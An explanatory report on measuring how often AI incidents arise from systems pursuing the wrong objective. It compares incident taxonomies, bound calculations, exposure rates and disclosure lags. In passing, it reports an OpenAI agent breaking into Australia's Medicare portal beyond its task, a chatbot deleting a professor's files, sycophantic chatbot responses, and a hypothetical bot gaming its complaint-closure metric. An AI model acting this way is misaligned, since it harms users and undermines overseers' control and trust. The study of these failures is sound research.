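Of the 16 newest entries in the November 2026 copy, six were hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany and Norway's limits on new data centres. Of the ten incidents, three were scams or frauds and two concerned workers who had lost their jobs. The others included an employee who uploaded colleagues' photos to ChatGPT, a security breach that exposed customer accounts, and a border-control system with technical faults. Only two, the OpenAI agent in Australia and the chatbot that deleted a professor's files, looked like possible objective mismatches.

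These entries cover only two days of news, so two out of ten does not reliably estimate the share. Even the two candidates are uncertain. In the second, a law professor asked Anthropic's Claude for a routine edit, and it deleted a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered. Claude may have misread a clear request, followed an ambiguous one too literally, or made an error while carrying out the right task. The monitor's labels (education, consumers, economic harm, content generation) would be the same in all three cases.

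The monitor is more useful for finding incidents than for measuring how common their causes are. It picks up stories from Serbia, Türkiye and South Korea within days, and its counts show which AI harms attract public attention. A researcher studying objective mismatches could collect candidate incidents from it, merge the duplicates, and then look for court records or technical reports that explain what went wrong.

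## What researchers find when they recode incidents by cause

Several research groups have re-sorted incidents from public databases into their own categories. None of them set out to count cases where a system pursued the wrong objective, so any estimate of the share of such cases depends on the closest available category, and most of the schemes have no category that is close.

### The MIT classification

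The broadest of these efforts is a tool built by Simon Mylius, in which a language model reads the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and classifies the incident using two taxonomies. Both come from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published documents maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind, such as fraud or false information, into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The causal taxonomy classifies them by who or what caused the risk (a human, the AI or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database presents the tool as a proof of concept.

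One subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", comes close to describing an objective mismatch. It covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, which may result from goal misgeneralization or reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers did not want).

The AI Incident Database publishes counts for 988 incidents but lists only the five most frequent subdomains, and this one is not among them. Its domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", has 261 incidents, of which 253 are in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight incidents across the domain's other four subdomains, so this one has at most eight.

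| Subdomain | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 25.6% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 19.5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 11.6% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 10.6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 8.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | at most 8 | at most 0.8% |

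This is the closest thing to a published share of objective mismatches, and it is probably too low. The subdomain's name suggests a system with a will of its own, and its definition mentions deception and seeking power. A language model classifying an incident about a hospital tool trained on the wrong variable could easily choose another subdomain. The counts also suggest that each incident gets only one subdomain, and many subdomains name a harm. If a mismatch leads to discrimination, the incident can be labeled as discrimination instead.

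The upper limit has also changed for reasons unrelated to AI failures. An older copy of the AI Incident Database counts listed 270 incidents in the system safety domain. Of these, 252 were classified as lack of capability, leaving 18 others. The domain's count later fell to 261 even though the total number of classified incidents grew, so some incidents must have changed labels.

The causal taxonomy doesn't isolate mismatches either. Of the 988 incidents, 71 percent are attributed to AI and 28 percent to humans, while 57 percent are classed as unintentional and 42 percent as intentional. Most mismatches would presumably be unintentional, but so would ordinary errors. Harm that an agent caused as an expected step towards a wrong goal might even count as intentional, because intent is defined by whether the outcome was expected in pursuing a goal.

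Timing is the least informative of the three. The classifier placed 97 percent of incidents after deployment, as expected in a database of harms from systems in use. Developers choose a training target long before deployment, but any harm to people comes afterwards.

A later count shows how the mix of incidents affects these shares. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 426 incidents, or 35 percent, which implies a total of about 1,200. System safety and failures account for 22 percent, or roughly 270 incidents. That is only slightly more than the 261 in the smaller set, where they made up 26 percent. The share fell mainly because the database had added so many scams and other misuse, which made up 57 percent of the incidents reported in 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that the share for lack of capability declined between 2021 and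 2025. This decline does not show that AI systems became more capable, though they may have.

### Two studies coded by hand

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another public archive of AI controversies. Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the sample, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion.

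The researchers classified incidents using 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", which cover both human and technical problems, and an incident could have more than one. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents (40 percent). The next most common were problems with how developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as facts (56).

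No failure mode covers pursuing the wrong objective. The closest is "failure to comply with contextual norms", in which a system doesn't meet its users' expectations, with 36 incidents (7 percent). But the examples Li and colleagues give are gibberish and parroting, and gibberish is usually due to a lack of capability. Some wrong-objective incidents could also be under other labels, such as the 13 failures of safety guardrails. The 7 percent is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of incidents in which a system pursued the wrong objective.

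The share of mismatches depends heavily on whether hallucinations count. Arguably, a model trained to produce plausible text has the wrong objective when its users want true text. If all 56 hallucinations counted as mismatches along with the 36 incidents above, the share could reach 18 percent. Others would say that the model has the right objective but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and incident reports can't resolve this disagreement.

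The coding instructions also make coders less likely to identify mismatches. Li and colleagues looked for the issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm. If a developer chooses a poor training target and a user relies on the output two years later, the user's decision is the more proximal one.

Li and colleagues adapted their failure modes from a 2022 taxonomy by Raji and colleagues, who had reviewed 283 publicly reported incidents to classify how AI systems fail to work. That taxonomy mostly covered engineering failures. Li and colleagues split its category of implementation failures into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms. They also added failure modes for misuse and other problems of use, which were common in their data. None of the categories derived from Raji and colleagues isolates a wrong objective, and Li and colleagues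 don't report how the original 283 incidents were distributed.

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 software developers who build products on top of existing AI models. They grouped the developers' worries into eight categories and applied these to all 874 incidents that the AI Incident Database held on 13 January 2025. Two annotators practised on two rounds of 50 incidents and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then labelled the remaining incidents independently and resolved disagreements as they went.

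| Failure category | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness of the model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leakage and privacy breaches | 18 | 2.1% |
| Pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% |

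The shares overlap because an incident could have several labels. Again, there is no category for a wrong objective, and the mismatches would be spread across more than one row. An agent that games its performance target might fall under reliability, and a biased proxy under harmful output.

Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 developers, and 97 percent rated the content of fine-tuning data (the data used to adapt an existing model) as very or extremely important. Only 8 percent of the incidents had that label. The gap could mean that the developers worry too much about data. It could also arise, as Gao and colleagues suggest, because the database shows failures from the user's side, where problems with data are hard to see. A wrong training objective is also hard for users to see.

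Both studies are also getting old. Gao and colleagues' sample ends in January 2025. The MIT counts cover 988 incidents, not many more than that sample, so they probably include few if any of the autonomous-agent incidents added to the databases in 2026.

### A taxonomy of responses

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify what people did after AI incidents, although they describe their work as a taxonomy of systemic AI failures. They combined 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to extract the responses described in each article and assign them to categories such as lawsuits, product restrictions or denials. The model found responses in about 6,900 articles and assigned 23,994 labels. The researchers checked 300 of the classified texts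 by hand.

"Model alignment" is one of the 32 labels, but it refers to a remedy. Even an exact count of that label would not show what share of failures involved a wrong objective, because a company can respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product, paying compensation or denying the problem. Each news article is also counted separately, so a widely reported incident counts many times.

One of their examples concerns disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels, restricted some videos by age, and said that thousands of people would look for harmful content. It might have responded this way whether its recommendation system had pursued viewing time at the expense of suitability (an objective mismatch), a content filter had performed badly, or uploaders had deliberately evaded the filter.

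### The health-cost case under three schemes

The health-cost software predicted patients' spending, but the hospitals wanted to know their medical needs. The cause of this failure is unusually well established, so the case is a good test of the classification schemes, which label it differently.

| Scheme | A label that fits | How the case appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | Bias |
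| Li and colleagues | Poor quality training data | Bad data |
| MIT | AI pursuing its own goals | Wrong objective |

The scores put Black patients at a disadvantage, so biased output is the obvious label under Gao and colleagues' scheme. An annotator could add a label for data, but no label would record that the target was wrong.

Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, so their sample would not include this software. If a coder applied their failure modes anyway, poor quality training data would fit well, because the definition includes data that reflects societal biases, and spending data reflects unequal access to care. But cleaning the data, the remedy that label implies, would have changed little, because the insurance claims were already a reasonably accurate record of spending. When the researchers kept the same data and trained a predictor on chronic conditions instead of cost,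 the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled.

The software fits the MIT scheme's definition of a system that acts against its designers' goals, but the classifier labelled the case as unfair discrimination. That label is also correct, but because the case appears to be allowed only one subdomain, it isn't counted as a wrong objective. The causal labels are just as open to interpretation. The AI produced the scores, but humans chose the target, and under MIT's definition a poor choice of training data is a human cause.

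In a hypothetical database of 100 such cases, coders could therefore defensibly label all or none of the incidents as objective mismatches.

### Bounds when causes are unknown

Suppose a researcher studies 100 incidents with a scheme that does have a label for objective mismatches. She labels 10 as mismatches and 50 as something else, and can't determine the cause of the other 40. If none of the 40 are mismatches, the share is 10 percent. If all of them are, it is 50 percent. Without further assumptions, the data can't narrow the range any more than this. For *N* incidents, of which *m* are labelled mismatches and *u* are unknown:

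**m / N ≤ share ≤ (m + u) / N**

Excluding the unknown cases gives 10 mismatches in 60 incidents, or about 17 percent. That figure holds for all incidents only if mismatches are equally common among the unexplained ones. They may well be more common there, because a wrong objective is hard to confirm from outside. If they were twice as common, the overall share would be 23 percent.

A better approach is to investigate a random sample of the unknown incidents thoroughly. If the researcher looked into 10 of the 40 and found three mismatches, her best estimate for all 40 would be 12, for an overall share of 22 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would still run from roughly 13 to 36 percent, but that is much narrower than 10 to 50. The sample has to be random because findings from only the incidents with the most press coverage might not apply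 to the rest.

Labelling errors widen the range. Suppose up to two of the 10 mismatch labels are wrong, and up to five of the 50 other incidents are really mismatches. The minimum then falls to 8 percent, and the maximum rises to 55 percent (the 10 labelled mismatches, the five missed cases and all 40 unknowns).

Labeling errors matter most when a category is small. At most eight of the 988 incidents in the MIT counts are labeled "AI pursuing its own goals". If only 5 percent of the other 980 were cases of a system pursuing the wrong objective that had been given a different label, there would be 49 of them, at least six times as many as the incidents under that label.

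The MIT data put only very wide bounds on the share of incidents that are objective mismatches. The data label 283 incidents as malicious use and 253 as lack of capability. The remaining 452 mostly have labels for a harm or a broad type of risk, which don't identify the cause. If the first two labels are correct and none of those incidents are mismatches, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 46 percent. If the incidents labelled as lack of capability could also be mismatches, the maximum rises to 71 percent. The true share is unlikely to be near the top of either range, but the labels don't rule it out.

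The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on one page that its classifier's labels agree with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it promises an article with the details. Its *How is AI harming us?*, which covers 1,600 incidents, states that the developers have relied on spot-checks and have not completed a systematic validation study. Both pages advise readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

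Even agreement at the level of human experts can leave a lot of uncertainty about how common a rare category is. Suppose two annotators each label 10 of 100 incidents as mismatches and agree on seven of them. They agree on 94 percent of all incidents, and their kappa is 0.67, close to what Gao and colleagues achieved. But six incidents were labeled mismatches by only one annotator, so the share of mismatches could be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, depending on how they settle their differences.

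Popchanovska and colleagues found that rewording their prompts changed the percentage of labels in each category by only 1 to 3 percent. This suggests that the results depend little on the wording, but they could still be inaccurate, because a model that misapplies a category could make the same mistake with every prompt.

### One cause or several

The calculations so far assume that each incident either is or isn't an objective mismatch. Some researchers would question whether failures can be divided this way.

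Giving each failure one cause can help people choose a remedy. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents by six mechanisms and checks them against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Harmful design, misuse and attacks are intentional. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which deploying a system in a particular setting has unintended consequences. Hoffmann argues that each mechanism needs its own remedy. Better security, for example, can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm. On this view, a regulator or company with a limited budget benefits from knowing which mechanism causes most of the harm.

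Hoffmann also acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once. Popchanovska and colleagues go further, arguing that serious failures rarely come from an isolated technical defect and usually involve some combination of poor design, weak testing and gaps in governance. Li and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submitted court filings citing cases that a chatbot had invented, without checking them. The false citations would not have reached the court if the chatbot hadn't invented them or if the lawyers had checked, so it is arbitrary to single out one failure as the cause.

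The number of causes per incident also seems to depend heavily on the scheme. Li and colleagues' counts come to about 1.1 failure modes per incident and Gao and colleagues' to about 1.5, while the first batch of incidents with GMF labels averaged 3.78. The samples differ, but all three draw on the AI Incident Database, and the incidents themselves probably don't differ this much in complexity.

When incidents have several causes, the share with a mismatched objective as their *main* cause depends on how coders choose among those causes. Suppose mismatches contributed to 30 of 100 incidents, and poor human oversight also contributed to 20 of those 30. A coder who had to choose one cause for each incident could report anything from 10 to 30 mismatches, and learning more about the incidents would not settle the number.

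The objection is weaker if coders estimate the share of incidents in which a mismatch *contributed* to the harm. In this example that share is 30 percent, whatever else went wrong. Coders can apply much the same test that the AI Incident Database's editors use for AI systems in general, and ask whether the harm would probably have happened if the system had pursued the right objective. This keeps most of the value of cause labels for prevention, because it estimates how many incidents a better objective would have avoided. Better oversight might have prevented some of the same incidents, so adding the shares for different causes together would count those incidents more than once.

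The evidence needed to answer the question is hard to find. For the health-cost software, it came from experiments with other training targets. Press reports rarely contain anything comparable, so a careful coder would have to mark many incidents as unknown. Of the schemes above, only MIT's has a label that comes close to a wrong objective, and coders seem to have to choose between that label and labels for harm. A separate field for objective mismatches, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", would avoid this problem and let researchers calculate the bounds directly.

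## Turning incident counts into rates when exposure is unknown

Estimating a rate requires a measure of exposure as well as labels for the cause of each incident, but no public register records which AI systems are in use or how heavily they are used. Mengesha and colleagues note that analysts rarely know how many people use a given system, how many decisions it makes or how many conversations it has.

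Incident records can't supply the missing exposure figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, draws on public disclosures, which are not a sample of deployed systems or of the tasks that agents run. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies with mature disclosure programmes appear more often than companies that publish little.

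### The choice of unit

Even with complete usage data, an analyst would have to choose a unit of exposure. Suppose two companies each run a coding agent for a month. Agent A has 100,000 users who each run two one-hour sessions. Agent B has 10,000 users who each run 50 three-minute sessions. Agent A fails 40 times and agent B 20 times.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
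| Failures | 40 | 20 | B |
| Failures per 10,000 users | 4 | 20 | A |
| Failures per 10,000 sessions | 2 | 0.4 | B |
| Failures per 10,000 agent-hours | 2 | 8 | A |

Agent B is five times worse per user, five times better per session and four times worse per hour. All three rates are correct, but they suit different decisions. An employer who wants to know how many staff will run into trouble this month needs the rate per user, while a programmer about to hand over one task needs the rate per session. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that analysts should treat exposure as part of what an evaluation measures, not as a correction to make afterwards.

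The same problem affects real figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second figure is lower even though it covers a wider set of signs, presumably because the same people also send many messages about other things. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the release, gave the 0.15 percent as a share of weekly conversations, which differs from a share of users because one person can hold many conversations in a week.

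The share of users affected in a week also doesn't determine the share affected in a year. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15 percent to 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. If the same people have such conversations every week, the yearly share is also 0.15 percent. If different people have them each week and the user base is stable, the yearly share is nearly 8 percent.

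### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with this kind of incomplete data. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" The analyst therefore has to choose a unit of exposure before looking at any totals.

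The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources, or proxies, into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

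The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Incident databases mainly supply a minimum for harm.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the two trends together give a class.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

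If the analyst cannot tell the direction of either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values because a constant bias cancels out. If a source records one harm in 100 in both years, its total is 100 times too low but its trend is correct. A change in the reporting probability would still distort the trend.

### The chatbot and self-harm case

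Mengesha and colleagues' main example compares conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source counts such conversations, so the researchers built both estimates from proxies.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide and took about 18 percent of them to be in the United States. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent over the period. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to the result, treating each such user as one conversation a week. Finally, they multiplied by the share of undesired responses, which they approximated from OpenAI's test results as 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and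 September, and 8 percent from October.

The table shows this calculation for the first and last months. The weekly conversation figures follow from the other rows by multiplication.

| Quantity | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users, worldwide | 140 million | about 850 million |
| US weekly users, all chatbots | about 34 million | about 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm per week | about 51,000 | about 365,000 |
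| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations per week | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

Annual exposure rose from about 4 million conversations to about 12 million, and harmful conversations from about 2.4 million to about 4 million. Harm per exposure fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. The classification is therefore "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds.

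To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Harm per exposure fell in about 82 percent of draws and rose in about 14 percent. The method counts only the difference between these two shares as classifiable, so the final probabilities are 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

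The annual totals also obscure a rise and fall in harmful conversations. The paper's inputs imply slightly fewer per week in December 2025 than in January 2024. If use grew steadily through 2025, the weekly number peaked at roughly 145,000 in July, just before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and then fell by about 80 percent. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

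### The same question in the incident database

For comparison, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for entries that matched the question. It found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses, and three composite stories about a wider pattern.

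An entry in this database can cover one death or everyone a product affects, so the language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered. The total was two for 2024 and somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase. One is about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A single entry can therefore represent tens of thousands of people, perhaps 100,000. The OpenAI entry arguably belongs in the denominator, because a user who expresses suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful response.

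The choice of numerator changes the direction of the trend. Divided by the exposure estimates above, all matching entries double from 0.5 to 1 per million conversations. Individual cases stay at 0.5 per million, because they tripled along with exposure. Only the estimate built from proxies shows a fall. The databases miss most of what the question asks about, since a bad response rarely becomes news unless someone is physically harmed. (The OECD monitor had the same problem, with many duplicates as well.)

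### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The fall from 60 to 33 percent does not depend on the 0.15 percent figure being right. Harmful conversations are a fraction of all the conversations in the estimate, so an error in the number of users or in the prevalence changes both totals by the same proportion. If the true prevalence were 0.3 percent, there would be 4.8 million harmful conversations out of 8 million in 2024 and 8 million out of 24 million in 2025, which are still 60 and 33 percent. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, so it may overstate the uncertainty these errors add.

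The result depends much more on the shares of undesired responses, which come from tests where OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counts as undesired any response that falls short of its guidelines, which could include responses that don't encourage self-harm. If the true shares were a tenth as large throughout, there would have been 400,000 harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. The trend would be unchanged, so it is more credible than the totals.

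Even the size of the improvement depends on the test. A drop from 20 to 8 percent is a 60 percent reduction, close to the 65 percent that OpenAI estimates for real use. But in two self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the failure rate fell by only 44 and 47 percent between the August and October versions of GPT-5. The evidence is weaker for the larger drop, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The shares imply that undesired responses fell by 87 percent between GPT-4o and the October version, but clinicians who compared the two models on hard conversations found a 52 percent reduction.

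The most doubtful assumption is that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and had similar users. This assumption matters more over time, because ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to about 60 percent during the two years. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable prevalence figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicide cases.

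Anthropic's test results suggest how much chatbots can differ. When a single message showed clear risk, its models responded appropriately 97 to 99 percent of the time. In simulated longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, and its predecessor Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. On a harder test, which had the models continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, the figures were 91 and 36 percent. Anthropic did not report how often users have such conversations.

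To roughly estimate how much these doubts matter, we can assume that use grew steadily through 2025 and that the other chatbots accounted for 40 percent of it from August.

| Assumption about undesired responses from August 2025 | Harm per exposure, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All chatbots improve as the paper assumes | 33% |
| Only ChatGPT improves, and the others stay at 60% | about 44% |
| All chatbots improve, but only by the clinicians' 52% | about 43% |
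| Only ChatGPT improves, and only by 52% | about 50% |

Harm per exposure falls from 60 percent in every row, but by much less in the last row. The direction of the change seems fairly robust, as long as the other chatbots did not get worse, but its size is not.

Repeating the exercise for 2026 would be difficult. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports relative improvements on difficult tests, such as a 50 percent improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no new prevalence figure. NPR was still using the 2025 figure in August 2026. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in simulated self-harm conversations, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Geo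 News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers an OpenAI report that gives exposure in minutes, but only for teenagers. An analyst could not combine these figures into a rate without further assumptions.

### From harmful responses to objective mismatches

The result is a rate for one behaviour, which can have several causes. A chatbot may go along with a user's despair because its training rewarded agreement, which would be an objective mismatch. It may also miss an indirect sign of distress or lose track of a long conversation, which are capability failures. Or the user might have deliberately worked around the safeguards. The estimate counts all of these together, so the rate of mismatches in 2025 could be from zero to 33 percent of the conversations.

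Some evidence suggests that training objectives contribute to harmful responses. Anthropic tested whether its models would correct course in conversations where an older model might have been too agreeable. The models did so in only 10 to 37 percent of cases. Anthropic attributes the differences between models partly to how strongly it had trained each one to push back, and describes a trade-off with warmth. However, the conversations were not limited to self-harm, and the percentages don't measure how many harmful responses in ordinary use result from training objectives.

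The label "undesired" is uncertain because the clinicians who scored responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A monitoring question can be about a mismatch directly if someone has already established the cause. For the health-cost software, one could ask how many patients with complex needs miss a place each year because the software ranks them by spending. The simulation at one hospital implied about 9 missed patients per 1,000 scored, and tools of this class score roughly 200 million people a year, which gives 1.8 million missed patients a year. This estimate assumes that every such tool has the same fault and every hospital has similar patients, an even larger extrapolation than the one from ChatGPT to all chatbots.

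### Cases that stayed unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues worked through four other cases in an appendix. They could classify only one, driverless cars ("mitigating", with 91 percent probability), because it had mandatory crash reports and estimates of miles driven.

For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The counts for large firms were too noisy to trust. Exposure here means the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or that nobody noticed, and no source has that number.

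Only a few wrongful arrests following facial-recognition errors are documented each year, while federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 facial-recognition searches over roughly five years. State and local police conduct most searches, but nobody systematically counts theirs. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of jurisdictions with the technology as their measure of exposure, and had to extrapolate from data that ended in 2020.

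For investment scams that use deepfakes, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims may not know that a video was fake, and older surveys suggest that only about 5 percent of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer bureau. The number of people who saw such a scam is unknown. (The paper's main text lists the cases slightly differently, with a voice-cloning fraud that is classifiable only against a weak denominator.)

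Other researchers have been more willing to use a stand-in for exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the use of deepfake software from the number of GitHub users who have starred the main open-source projects, giving less weight to older stars. It also corrects for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention. Stars are easy to count, but they measure interest among programmers, and one person with one program can make thousands of deepfakes.

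*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents. The use index is rising substantially faster, and this result held up in extensive sensitivity tests. But the comparison has only three annual data points, and the use index mostly reflects consumer products. Companies also have reasons to hide failures, so a decline in the share of failures reported could explain part of the gap.

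### Failure rates from operators' own records

The organisations that run AI systems could avoid many of these proxies, because they can count their own decisions. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out what they would need to record. Their framework splits the expected loss per decision into three factors:

**expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average severity of harm**

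The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets past human checks and does harm. In an invented example, a bank's software assesses 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them, or 30. With almost full automation, 85 percent of the failures go through, causing 25.5 harmful incidents a month. If staff review the larger applications and catch most of the errors, 15 percent of the failures go through, causing 4.5 incidents. Incidents fall by 82 percent even though the software still fails on 3 percent of applications.

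A public database could at best record the 4.5 incidents. To recover the full rate of 30 failures per 1,000 decisions, the bank would also need a log of near misses, meaning the 25.5 failures that its staff caught. Srivastava and Sah also suggest using tests before deployment with known error rates, though OpenAI's deliberately hard tests show that such rates may not match those in ordinary use. Srivastava and Sah think the most direct way to obtain denominators is to form partnerships with operators, who would share private audit data. Their framework is Bayesian, so an operator can start from a typical rate for its industry and update it as its own records accumulate.

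Estimating the rate of rare failures requires a large audit. If an operator checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The paper is theoretical and contains no measured rates. It also assumes that a system's failure rate doesn't depend on how much an operator automates, which may be wrong if operators test highly automated systems more thoroughly.

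The 3 percent in the bank example combines misspecified models with data errors and unusual cases, so the log would need a field for the cause to isolate objective mismatches. The log would also contain only failures that reviewers recognise, and reviewers who checked the health-cost scores against later spending would have found few.

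## Why failures are found late and often not disclosed

Operators can overlook a failure even when they log their own decisions, or notice it and not disclose it. Both problems lower the reporting probability, one of the three factors behind every incident count. They probably affect objective mismatches more than most other failures.

### Where a failure drops out of the record

Sometimes nobody notices a failure. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident has the resources to bring a claim, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

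At other times someone notices the harm but does not recognise the cause. A loan officer might see the model refuse good customers and blame bad data or a strict lending policy. Any record the lender makes will then list the wrong cause.

A company may know that its AI system failed and not disclose it. Developers and deployers can collect detailed data on incidents involving their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse reports that a company keeps private. Journalists report some of these incidents, but *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news stories tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies.

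Finally, a company may publish an account that leaves out the cause. This is not necessarily evasive, since the company may not know the cause yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as an open question how much information about causes to seek in a first report when later reports will follow.

### When the measured figure looks good

Companies usually monitor a system by comparing its output with the target they gave it. This comparison tends to reveal when the system lacks capability, but the results can look excellent even when the target itself is wrong.

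Suppose a company rates its customer-service chatbot by the share of complaints it closes, which is usually 80 percent. Somebody would investigate if that share fell to 60 percent because the chatbot misunderstood customers. But if the chatbot learned to close complaints without resolving them, the share might rise to 95 percent, and the company would probably be pleased. The failure would show up in the number of customers who call again or leave, which a different department may track.

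The health-cost software also looked good by its own measure. The study that exposed it used patient records from 2013 to 2015 and appeared in October 2019, so the fault took roughly four years or more to become public. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to the study's publication, so its date doesn't show this delay.

### Dated cases from 2026

The *detection lag* is the time from a failure to its discovery, and the *disclosure lag* is the further time until the public learns of it. Most records contain too few dates to separate the two. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Commission's reporting framework distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection, but frameworks vary in the information they require.

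The best-documented case of 2026 is a breach of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible government agency on 10 September, which was 84 days after the agent first accessed the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on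 23 September (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*).

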